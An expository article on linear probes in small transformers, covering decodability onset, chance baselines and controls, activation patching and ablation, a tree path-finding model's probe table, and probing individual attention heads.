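# Linear probes in small transformers: when a variable becomes readable, and what a chance-level result means

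## Probes, the residual stream and attention heads

A linear probe is a statistical model, usually a logistic or linear regression, that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs that were not used to fit it, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover that property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started the practice of fitting a separate probe after every layer. They studied image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the raw input to 31% in the deepest block they list.

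The object in the picture is an obvious probe target for an image classifier, but nobody knows which intermediate quantities a language model ought to compute on ordinary text. Puzzles avoid this problem because the experimenter can calculate the intermediate steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a shuffled list of links that join 16 nodes into one closed ring, then a start node and a number of hops. They trained the models to output only the node where the walk ends. Probes can show at which depth, and at which place in the prompt, each node along the walk becomes readable.

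### How a transformer moves information

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in these puzzles are mostly single symbols such as digits or brackets. The place of a token in the sequence is its position. An embedding table turns the token at position i into a vector, x_i(0), and each layer then adds to that vector twice:

x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here a_i(l) is the output of the layer's attention sublayer at position i, and m_i(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), which takes x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) as input. The running total x_i is the residual stream of position i. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers until something cancels it.

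Only the attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. At position i, a head forms a query from the stream at i, and a key and a value from the stream at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets each position's weight, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the width of the stream. The MLP applies the same function to every position separately, so it can transform, sometimes drastically, only what a position already holds. The normalisation step that rescales the stream before each sublayer also acts on each position separately.

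Elhage and colleagues illustrate the rule with a transformer that has no layers, which embeds the current token and maps the embedding straight to a prediction. No information from other positions can reach that prediction, so the best the model can do is guess which token usually follows the current one.

In these models, a causal mask also sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so x_i depends only on tokens 1 to i. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), a study of Greek sentences, used probes to predict the type of a relative clause. Before the words that determine the type, the probes stayed at chance in every layer because the mask hid those words. After those words, the probes beat chance from the early layers on, did best in the middle of the network and fell back towards chance at the end.

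### Fitting a probe and choosing where to put it

The recipe is short. The researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, stores the activation vector h from one chosen place, labels each vector with the true value of the variable, and fits

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's weights. For a number, g does nothing; for a category it is the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. No gradient flows back into the network. Fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so there are no bad local optima to get stuck in. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of W.

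A probe with hundreds of inputs can fit its own training examples by accident, so only its score on held-out data counts. Sesodia and colleagues put five questions about the same ring into each prompt and split the data by prompt, with 4,000 prompts for fitting and 1,000 for testing. Splitting by question could have put the same ring in both sets. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports a comparable design on a larger model, with 20,000 training examples for 1,280 activation dimensions, separate test prompts, and eight repeats with fresh data to show the spread of results.

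Researchers usually score probes for categorical variables by accuracy. When one value is rare, they often prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). For numerical variables they use R², one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. Some report a correlation instead, as *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does for nesting depth. Correlation is less strict than R² because it ignores errors of scale and offset.

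A probe can sit at any point where the network has a vector:

- Directly after the embedding, the stream at i holds its own token (and, in some architectures, its position), so a probe there measures what the variable owes to those alone.
- Between the attention sublayer and the MLP, the stream holds what this layer's heads have just brought in, before the MLP reworks it.
- After the whole layer is the most common choice, and the coarsest of those on the stream.
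- On a single head output, the probe sees one head's contribution without the rest of the stream, which can tie the transport of a variable to a particular head.

### Onset as the latest arrival

Suppose that a variable depends on tokens elsewhere in the prompt, and that the token at position i and the position itself give no information about it. The embedding x_i(0) then contains no information about the variable, so no probe on it can beat chance. If a probe on x_i(l) does beat chance on held-out data, attention must have brought information about the variable to position i by layer l, because no other operation moves information between positions.

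Researchers call the first layer at which a variable passes some stated threshold its onset. The information needed to compute the variable may have reached the position earlier, because a linear probe can only read a variable that is linearly encoded. For example, suppose a head has copied two independent random bits, a and b, to position i along two separate directions of the stream, and the variable is their exclusive or, which is 1 when the bits differ. A linear regression from a and b to that variable has an R² of exactly zero, because the average of each bit is the same whichever value the variable takes. If the MLP then computes a single hidden unit, max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1, the exclusive or equals a + b minus twice that unit, and a linear probe after the MLP recovers it perfectly. The onset therefore falls after the MLP, although both bits were at position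 i before it.

Alain and Bengio use the data processing inequality to make the same distinction between information and readability. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. A deeper layer of their image networks therefore never holds more information about the image than the layer before it, yet probes do better on the deeper layer. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump. The dump holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person couldn't use it to decide whether to run from the lion.

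In a transformer, the data-processing inequality applies to the residual streams of all positions taken together. A single position's stream can gain information from other positions through attention, but it can't gain information through an MLP. A variable that first becomes readable after an MLP was therefore already present, in some form, in that MLP's input. The layer where a variable becomes readable is the latest point at which it could have entered the stream, and it may have entered several layers earlier.

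A variable that becomes readable at one layer may not stay readable in later ones. The Greek probes lost most of their accuracy in the final layers. A later layer may cancel what an earlier one wrote, or re-encode it in a form that no linear probe can read, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these happened.

The derivation assumed that position i carries no information about the variable by itself, which is often false. If the variable correlates with the token at i, a probe can score above chance from the embedding onwards, even though no information has moved there from other positions. Part of speech is the classic example, since most words are usually used as one part of speech. The position itself can also be informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that a probe for whether a model will succeed from a given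 state can do well by identifying the state's position and predicting the typical success rate there. Its control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking.

Sesodia and colleagues avoid most of this problem by placing their probe on the space token just before the answer. That token is identical in every prompt, so the probe cannot use its embedding to distinguish between nodes.

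### Chance level, controls and baselines

Chance level is the score of the best predictor that ignores the activations. For accuracy on K equally common classes, it is 1/K. *Shifting Mechanisms* has one probe with 20 classes and a chance level of 5%, and another with 82 classes and a chance level of about 1.2%. If some classes are more common than others, chance level is the share of the most common class, which is higher than 1/K. For R², the equivalent baseline predicts the mean of the training fold and scores zero or slightly below on held-out data. F1 can be high even at chance level. If a share p of the cases is positive, calling every case positive gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a balanced variable.

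Sometimes the fair baseline is even higher. One variable in *Refit the Probe* (2026) is which of the six permutations of three objects a sequence of moves has produced so far. A uniform guess would be right 16.7% of the time, but the study sets its baseline at 17.7%, the accuracy achievable from position alone.

A null result is a probe score that cannot be statistically distinguished from chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists inferring from low probe accuracy that "the property is not encoded" among the inappropriate uses of probing. The exclusive-or example shows why, since the probe fails before the MLP even though all the information is present there.

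For a shuffled-label control, the researcher permutes the labels at random and fits the same probe again. The resulting accuracy is due to the fitting procedure and the label frequencies. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on such a control. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this measure in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, with a stricter control than a plain shuffle. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, the same in training and test data, so that a probe could succeed by memorising words. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but memorisation could account for more of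 the second probe's accuracy.

After a plain shuffle of the labels, a probe can memorise nothing that helps on new inputs, so its held-out score falls to chance. In *Refit the Probe*, the shuffled controls stay within about a fifth of a percentage point of the baseline in every layer, while most of the real probes score close to 100%. Selectivity measured this way is therefore little more than accuracy above chance. It helps detect a leaky split or a miscalculated chance level, but is much less useful for detecting a probe that relies on the wrong cue. Its maximum also depends on the number of classes. Sesodia and colleagues set the onset at a selectivity of 0.5, which is reasonable for 16 nodes, where a perfect probe has a selectivity of about 0.94. For a balanced yes-or-no variable, 0.5 is the maximum, so thresholds do not carry over from one task to another.

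Two more baselines help show how much of a high score is due to training. The untrained-model baseline uses the same probe on the same architecture with its initial random weights. It can be surprisingly strong because random layers already mix their inputs in useful ways. In a small digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% at the input to 2% before the network had been trained. The input-only baseline predicts the variable from the raw inputs, without the network. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses both baselines on one small transformer and finds that correlations with the raw inputs explain part but not all of the probes' success. Below, a variable counts as linearly decodable only if a linear probe clearly beats the stated baselines on held-out data.

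### Does the architecture favour linear readout?

A probe can be any function, but the usual reason for choosing a linear one is that the network's own parts also start with linear maps. Attention heads compute queries, keys and values as linear maps of the normalised stream, and the output layer computes its scores the same way. A later head could therefore use a single matrix to pick up a variable that a linear probe can find.

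In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) state this as a theorem. They assume that a feature has the same value in several contexts and that a linear interface of the network, such as a head's value-and-output map or the output layer, reads it out. Then there is a fixed vector w whose product with the activation gives the feature's readout in every context. If two contexts have the same readout, their activations can differ only at right angles to w. The relevant part of the feature therefore lies in one subspace that does not change with the context, and simple linear methods can find it.

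On one account, a linear output layer forces a network to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, while a nonlinear one allows that pattern but doesn't require it. To test this, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model got about 95% of the validation problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some training runs the network formed the circular pattern anyway, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others.

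The experiment is instructive, but the theorem is narrower than its name ("Invariant Subspace Necessity") suggests. Its definition of a feature includes linear decodability, so it establishes that anything a linear interface reads must be linearly readable, but not which variables a network reads that way. An intermediate result that only the next MLP uses need not be one of them, because the MLP's hidden units can combine several directions before the MLP produces its output. Saurez and colleagues also exempt features that act through query-key matching, which multiplies two linear maps together.

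In a note titled *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt, co-author of the control-task paper, objects to arguments that rely on the stream's linearity. He asks "linear with respect to what?" The stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, but this additivity is of little use. Adding a vector v at some layer does not simply shift the later stream by v, because every subsequent MLP and normalisation step responds nonlinearly to the change. A network without residual connections is "linear" in its layer outputs in the same empty sense, and beginning with a matrix multiplication does not make a function linear. Hewitt grants one exception, the last layer, where the predicted log-probabilities are linear in the stream up to a normalising constant. Elsewhere, he wants probes and similar methods to be judged by their empirical results.

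Hewitt seems to be right on this point, at least for the layers where most probing happens. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe that the earlier theoretical guarantees they review cover only the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and that nobody has explained why. They propose limiting each claim of linear representation to one model, location, feature and input distribution. They also distinguish the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that the network uses it, and no probe can settle the second claim.

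### Interventions

To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers change its activations and observe the output. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, store an activation, and insert it into a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting a single activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to account for the difference between the two outputs. Sesodia and colleagues patch between two prompts with the same ring but different start nodes, and repeat the procedure on an untrained model as a control.

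Patching a component can leave the output unchanged even when that component carries relevant information, so *PatchLens* is too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the information was elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a circuit whose output needs two components at once. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, although both carry information the answer depends on. Inserting corrupted activations into a clean run reveals both. When either component is enough on its own, restoring clean activations reveals both, and inserting corrupted ones misses them.

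Ablation removes part of the network's computation instead of swapping it. The researcher can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over the data, or delete one direction w from the stream by subtracting (h·w/‖w‖²)w from each activation h. If performance collapses, the deleted part mattered, provided the deletion did no wider damage. But performance may hold even when the network used that part, because it may have a second copy of the information or another route to the answer. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

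The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output layer directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a prediction at every depth without fitting any parameters or changing the model's run. The lens can reveal only what the output vocabulary can express, and only if it is in the format the output layer uses. Hewitt's objection applies fully here, since the architecture doesn't require middle layers to use that format.

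Attention masking is the most direct test of how information moves between positions. The researcher stops position i from attending to position j, in chosen layers or heads, by forcing the attention weight to zero. This can narrow down when the information moved, which the layer where a variable becomes readable doesn't settle. Suppose a variable that originates at j becomes readable at i after layer 5. If blocking the connection from layer 3 onwards leaves the probe's score intact, direct attention from i to j in those layers wasn't needed, and the information may well have reached i by layer 2. It may also have gone through a third position, k, which attended to j in an early layer and to which i attended in a later one. To rule out that route, the mask has to cover k as well.

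## Finding a path through a tree: a variable moved by one head

When a layer has only one attention head, all information that moves between positions in that layer passes through that head. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) analyzed a network built this way in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. The result is early and comes from a single trained model, but its main probe table is small enough that the architecture explains nearly every cell.

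The transformer has six layers, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters. Its task is to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf, the goal. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges, then the goal and the root, and the model outputs the nodes of the path one at a time. After training on 150,000 random trees with shuffled edge lists, it got the entire path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

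A five-node prompt in the same format looks like this:

2→1, 3→2, 0→4, 0→3 | 1 : 0

The goal is 1, the root is 0, and the correct output is 3, 2, 1. Each edge is two tokens, the source (parent) and then the target (child). A node has a different token for each role, so "3" and "→3" are separate tokens.

The first step is the hard one because node 0 has two children, 4 and 3, and neither edge shows which of them leads to the goal. Going up from the goal, node 1, is easier because every node has only one parent, so the only path is from 1 to 2 to 3 to 0. The model has to do the equivalent in a single forward pass, since it can't write anything down before it outputs the 3.

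### The probe table, cell by cell

Brinkmann and colleagues fitted logistic regressions on 8,000 examples and tested them on another 8,000. The scores are F1:

| Variable | Position of the probe | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge [A][B] | target token B | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Edge [A][B] | source token A | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Goal | path position | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Before layer 1, the stream at B holds only B's own token and its position in the prompt, so the first column works as an input-only baseline. The probe can read one end of the edge from this stream, but the other end could be any of 15 nodes. Without the activations, there would be 240 possible edges. The paper reports no shuffled-label control and no untrained model for these probes, and it doesn't explain how it averages F1 over the edges. These omissions would matter if the scores in the second column were middling,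 but they could explain little of a jump from 0.11 to 1.00.

The same edge stays almost unreadable at A because B comes one position later, and the causal mask prevents A from attending to it in any layer. This null result would hold for any weights, and a nonlinear probe or more data wouldn't change it, so it isn't evidence about what the model learned.

The score can still exceed the baseline despite the mask, because the tokens before A can narrow down B. Every node except the root is a target exactly once, so a node that has already appeared as a target can't be B. In the five-node prompt, 1, 2 and 4 have all appeared as targets before the last 0, which leaves only 3. Brinkmann and colleagues restrict their analysis to lists that run from the leaves up to the root. For 16-node lists in that order, guessing evenly among the remaining nodes would be right 22% of the time on average, compared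 with 7% when using only the token at A. The information in these earlier tokens could explain the small rise from 0.13 to 0.19, but the paper doesn't test this.

The goal comes before the root and the path in the prompt, so the mask lets every path position attend to it. Before layer 1, a path position holds only its own node and the probe scores 0.03, but after that layer the probe scores 1.00.

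### What one head per layer settles

The residual stream at B had no information about A before layer 1 but did afterward, so attention must have brought it in. Layer 1 has only one head, so that head must have moved it. If the layer had eight heads, any one of them or several together could have produced the same probe score of 1.00, and the researcher would have to probe each head's output separately to find out which.

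If the head is in layer 1, we also know where it read A from. Every other position still holds only its own token, so the head must have taken A from the source position. In later layers this inference fails even with one head, because other positions may already hold A.

The probe doesn't show how the head finds the right position, so Brinkmann and colleagues inspected the weights. The head's query and key matrices, applied to the position embeddings, give the highest scores where a target position attends to the position just before it. The head is thus a variant of the heads that copy from the previous token, except that at the end of the prompt, from the goal onwards, it attends to the goal.

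The probe also does not show that later layers use the joined edge. The paper reports no intervention on the joined edges alone, so the evidence for this step is the probes, the weights, and the fact that later steps need it.

Theory shows most clearly why they need it. A head that searches the prompt for edges leaving node q can find the source token q, but the child isn't stored there. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that for a one-layer transformer to return the child of a queried node in a dense graph of N nodes, its size (heads times width times numerical precision) must grow at least in proportion to N². A two-layer transformer can carry out a full depth-first search, writing one step at a time, with a size proportional to N log N. Its first layer only copies from the preceding token. After that layer, the target position holds both ends of the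 edge and the source position holds only its own node, as in the probe table.

### Climbing one edge per layer

After layer 1 of the trained model, the final position of the five-node prompt holds the goal, 1. In layer 2, the head's query at that position matches the target token →1, and the head copies the parent stored there, 2. Layer 3 fetches the parent of 2, which is 3, and layer 4 fetches the parent of 3, which is 0. Since 0 is the current node, the next node on the path is 3.

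Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. Layer 1 has to join the edges and fetch the goal. The remaining L−1 layers can each climb one edge, so a six-layer model can climb five.

They tested the climb with causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that starts from a hypothesis about what an activation represents. The researcher replaces the activation with one from another input on which, according to the hypothesis, it represents the same thing. If the hypothesis is right, performance should survive. Here the hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal into the final position. The researchers generated pairs of trees that share this node, put the head's output from one tree into the run on the other, and computed

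share of loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacement, and L_random is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. A value of 1 means that the replacement left the loss unchanged. The value is negative if the model does worse than guessing, which can happen when it assigns high probability to wrong answers.

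For paths of up to five edges, the model recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in layers 1 to 4 did, but it failed for layers 5 and 6, where the replacements made the model assign high probability to wrong answers.

This is stronger evidence than a probe could give. It shows that the heads don't need to pass on anything beyond the hypothesised node. By itself, it doesn't show that every head is needed, because replacing the output of a head that made no difference would also be harmless. But the attention patterns fall on the expected edges one layer after another, which makes it plausible that every head is needed.

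The paper gives less probe evidence for the climb. It has no table of when each ancestor of the goal becomes readable at the final position, but it fits linear maps from intermediate layers to the next output token and shows their top predictions for four example trees.

### Partial paths at other positions

Many paths in a 16-node tree are longer than five edges, and the model usually gets those right too, by climbing from several places at once. Brinkmann and colleagues use the name "register tokens" for positions that hold nothing the model still uses, such as commas, or source tokens that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. The first head copies a node into such a position, and the next heads climb from there as they do from the goal.

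Suppose the final position has reached B on the path B→C→goal, and a register token holds A→E→B. The final position can then move up two edges in one layer by copying from the register token.

The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the mask prevents their starting nodes from depending on the goal. Each register position usually starts from the same node across trees. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 comes later in the prompt or is a leaf.

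A linear probe on the register tokens after layer 4 recovered the edges of the partial paths with an F1 of 92.82%. The researchers derived the path labels for this probe from the nodes that the model's heads had attended to. The paper gives no baseline for the score, but this probe needs one because each position usually starts from the same node, so part of the label can be predicted from the position alone.

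The patching experiment is more convincing. The researchers replaced the streams at the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect for paths of up to four edges, very little for paths of five, and a large effect for longer paths, which the model can't complete by climbing from the goal alone. Patching replaces everything stored at those positions, so it can't show that only the partial paths mattered there.

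### A null result that the mask does not force

The last two layers also run a cruder procedure. At the final position, probes for the children of the current node score an F1 of 0.00 after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. Probes for whether those children are leaves score 0.00, 49.71% and 95.76% after the same layers.

The zeros differ from the null result at A because the final position can attend to every edge in the prompt. They also don't rule out faint information about the children after layer 4. A current node has one or two children among 16 nodes, so if the probe gives a yes or no for each node, predicting yes every time would earn an F1 of 0.12 to 0.22. A score of exactly zero suggests that the probe predicted no every time, as a logistic regression does when the information is too faint to bring any case to a probability of one half.

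The weights of the two heads show that they attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its target and raises the score of its source. Nodes already on the path also lose score. In the five-node prompt, the edges 2→1 and 3→2 lower the score of 1, leave the score of 2 unchanged and raise the score of 3. The model would correctly pick 3 without tracing the goal, and the same arithmetic would still favour 3 if the goal were 4.

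The heuristic is therefore an informed guess that avoids dead ends. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left the last two heads' contributions from the target positions and register tokens untouched, the model kept most of its performance at all path lengths.

### Later work on path-finding

The limit of one edge per layer is specific to this model's procedure, and other transformers exceed it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer, one-head models without a causal mask on directed graphs without cycles. They perturbed attention weights and inputs to reconstruct which operations mattered for each answer. In the trained models, each node's position gathered the set of nodes reachable from it, and a layer could merge two such sets, so the sets could double in size with every layer. The method did not find this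 algorithm in an untrained model. Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer, also without a causal mask, that uses k layers to check whether the goal lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, for k of at least 3. With six layers, it can check up to nine steps, while the tree model can climb five from the goal.

Training may not find such a procedure. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a centre and the model has to name the first node of the branch that ends at the target. Each eight-layer, one-head model was trained on a single branch length, with no credit for intermediate steps. The models learned to look ahead three steps but failed at four, and extra layers or heads didn't help. When they succeeded with three or more branches, attention concentrated on the path and ran backwards from the target. When they failed, the correct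 branch got about as much attention as it would by chance, such as 0.25 with four branches. The random trees of Brinkmann and colleagues mix short and long paths, which probably made the climb easier to learn.

Backward tracing also occurs in models with more than one head per layer. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports the same attention pattern in a standard model with eight layers and eight heads. But the shortest-path model in *Spectral Journey* (2025) relies on distances between learned embeddings instead of climbing edge by edge.

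Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, showed that a one-layer transformer can learn the task if it is allowed to write out its steps. One head is enough to write the path from goal to root. Writing the path from root to goal takes two heads, because the model first writes the path upwards and then reverses it. One head fetches the next edge, and the other tracks the direction and switches it at the root. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting from zero weights, finds this solution and that it works on unseen trees. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar way to split the work between two heads, one of which promotes the move back up at leaves that aren't the goal.

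The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes the step shown in the probe table, because its input already gives each edge as one joined vector. In its construction, each of the two heads also writes to its own coordinates of the output, whereas the heads of an ordinary transformer share one residual stream.

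## Probing single heads in a two-layer copying model

Unlike the tree model, most transformers have several heads per layer, so researchers have to probe each head's output separately to find out which head moved a variable. A small model that continues repeated sequences is a good place to start. It has two attention layers and no MLPs, so one can work out by hand what each head's output should contain.

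### What a head writes

At position i, a head gives each position j that it can attend to a weight A_ij, and adds this vector to the stream:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here x_j is the normalised stream at j, W_V is the head's value matrix and W_O is its output matrix. The usual code stacks the weighted sums of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as adding the separate head outputs.

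The weights A_ij determine where the information comes from, and the product W_O W_V determines what the head copies from there. A probe on h_i measures the joint result and has no access to the weights themselves, which causes one of the null results below.

Some researchers probe the weighted sum before W_O, which often has only 64 dimensions. W_O maps this small space into the much larger residual stream, normally without losing information, so a linear probe can read the same variables before or after W_O.

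### Which variable should appear where

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the circuit on the prompt "a b c a b", which the model should continue with c. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token, so the residual stream at c also holds b. In the second layer, an induction head at the final b forms a query that matches the key at c, because that key comes from the copied b. The head then attends to c and copies it to the output.

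| Vector | At c | At the final b |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | c | b |
| Output of the previous-token head | b | a |
| Output of the induction head | no earlier c to match | c |

If the tokens are random, a probe for the next token at the final b should therefore score at chance on the embedding and after the first layer, then perfectly on the induction head's output. One layer can't make the next token readable because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the token to copy and the repeated token initially share no information.

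The table depends on which algorithm the model uses. Elhage and colleagues mention an alternative, pointer arithmetic, for models whose position embeddings enter the residual stream. A first-layer head at the final b could find the earlier b and copy its position, and a second-layer head could then attend to the next position. Both algorithms predict c, but only pointer arithmetic requires the earlier b's position to be available at the final b after the first layer, so probing for it there would help distinguish them.

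### Evidence from the weights and from attention

Researchers have mostly identified these heads without probing their outputs. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrix that forms a second-layer head's attention scores by the W_O W_V of each first-layer head, then compared the size of the product with what random matrices would give. In their model, only one first-layer head contributed significantly to the keys of second-layer heads. This result comes from the weights alone and shows which outputs a later head can read. A software bug affected the original diagram of these scores, and the article now links to a corrected one.

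Their behavioural test is more convincing. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, as the theory predicts. The previous-token head didn't match the table exactly. It also attended a little to the current token and to the one two places back, so a probe might read those tokens from its output too.

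*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) found the same circuit in models trained on associative recall. The prompt lists pairs of tokens, then repeats the first member of each pair, and the model has to supply the second. In three training runs, the repeated tokens put 93%, 84% and 69% of their second-layer attention on the right partner. For more than 99% of the 4,096 possible first members, the second-layer key at the partner was the same in the two samples compared. This comparison is close to a probe for the preceding token, but it doesn't show that different tokens produce different keys.

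Two papers use the word "probe" for methods that don't fit a classifier to activations, and so don't measure what can be decoded from a head's output. In *What Survives the Reset*, the probe is a test of attention on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the right token, on average. The "memory recall probes" in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) are calculated from weight matrices.

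More than one head may also do the same job. The two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has eight heads per layer, including two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Probes could succeed on both heads of a pair, and removing one might then change little.

### Head-by-head probe results

In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a method close to head-by-head probing in a small transformer. Their two-layer models, which included MLPs, received 64 vectors and had to find the maximum of each of six functions over those vectors. For each first-layer head, they fitted a linear map from the stream after attention to the input vector that the head attended to most. They measured the squared error relative to the squared length of that vector.

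With six heads in each layer, the error was about 0.03 for every head, compared with 0.32 to 0.49 in the untrained model. With five heads in each layer, one fewer than the task requires, the error was 0.17 to 0.24. The researchers then tried to recover the vector with the second-highest attention weight. In the six-head model, the error was 0.38 to 0.53 before training and 0.41 to 0.42 after.

Yu and colleagues conclude that softmax attention concentrates only on the top position. The contrast is striking, but the tables don't give the error of a constant guess, so an error of 0.41 could be chance level or could mean that some information remains. The maps also take the whole stream as input, so a vector that one head attended to could have reached the stream through another head.

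Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) did separate the heads in a much larger model, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. Its encoder has about 300 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, and takes in images and brightness measurements of galaxies. When they probed for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, R² was 0.72 at the embedding, 0.79 after the first attention sublayer and 0.82 after the MLP that follows it. Attention accounts for most of the first layer's gain. But these probes read the average over all positions, so the gain doesn't show that redshift information reached any particular position.

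In the same layer, Head 1 gave the best probe for seven of eight properties. For spatial extent, which measures how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small aperture, its R² was 0.767, and the next-best head's was 0.643. Other heads also carried this information. Every head scored at least 0.448, all twelve together reached 0.891, and the eleven without Head 1 reached 0.771.

Li and colleagues used the same design on a language model in 2023, probing every head of LLaMA-7B for truthfulness. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) did the same for sycophancy in newer models and found the signal concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. Probing so many heads calls for a correction for multiple comparisons, because some will beat chance by luck. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) instead joins the outputs of all heads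 in a layer into one vector before probing. This can detect variables spread across several heads, but it can't show which head carries a variable.

### Three ways for a head to score at chance

Suppose one head copies a random bit a, another copies an independent random bit b, and the variable is their exclusive or. Whatever the value of a, the variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first head's output contains no information about it. The same is true of the second head. Even the best possible nonlinear probe on either output alone would score 50%. A probe would need both outputs to recover the variable.

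Real models divide information between heads. In a maze-solving model from *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), one first-layer head attends more to cells of even parity and another to cells of odd parity. Neighbouring cells have opposite parity, so each head tends to pick up one end of a connection. A probe on one head might identify that end perfectly but only pick at random among its neighbours for the other. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar division in a model that places digits in a grid. The researchers passed single head outputs through the model's output layer and found heads that each handle one constraint, such as one group of columns. Each of these heads lowers the scores of digits already present there and raises those of absent ones, so whether a digit is allowed can depend on several heads.

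In preliminary work described in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues replaced an attention layer of an 18-layer language model with a simplified version trained to match it, made of 100,000 features that could each draw on a mix of heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the layer equally well. This suggests that features are commonly spread over several heads in larger models.

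Noise can also hide a variable in the output of a single head when the variable is clear in the sum of the heads. Let v be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. One head writes v + n along some direction and another writes −n along the same direction, so together they add exactly v to the stream. A linear probe on the first head has an R² of about 0.01 and an accuracy of 54%, which can't be reliably distinguished from chance with a few hundred test examples. With enough data this probe would beat chance, but no probe on the second head could, because that head's output is independent of v. A linear probe on both outputs together would recover v perfectly.

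This kind of cancellation is plausible in trained models. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads clear parts of the stream by writing the negative of what is already there, though they present this only as a possibility.

A variable can also determine where a head attends without being part of what the head copies. Suppose that a variable s selects one of two positions, each of which holds an independent random bit, and the head copies the bit from the selected position. The output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whichever position s selects, so no probe on the output can recover s. Changing s while the bits stay fixed still changes the output whenever the two bits differ, which is half of the time. A probe can read s directly from the attention weights.

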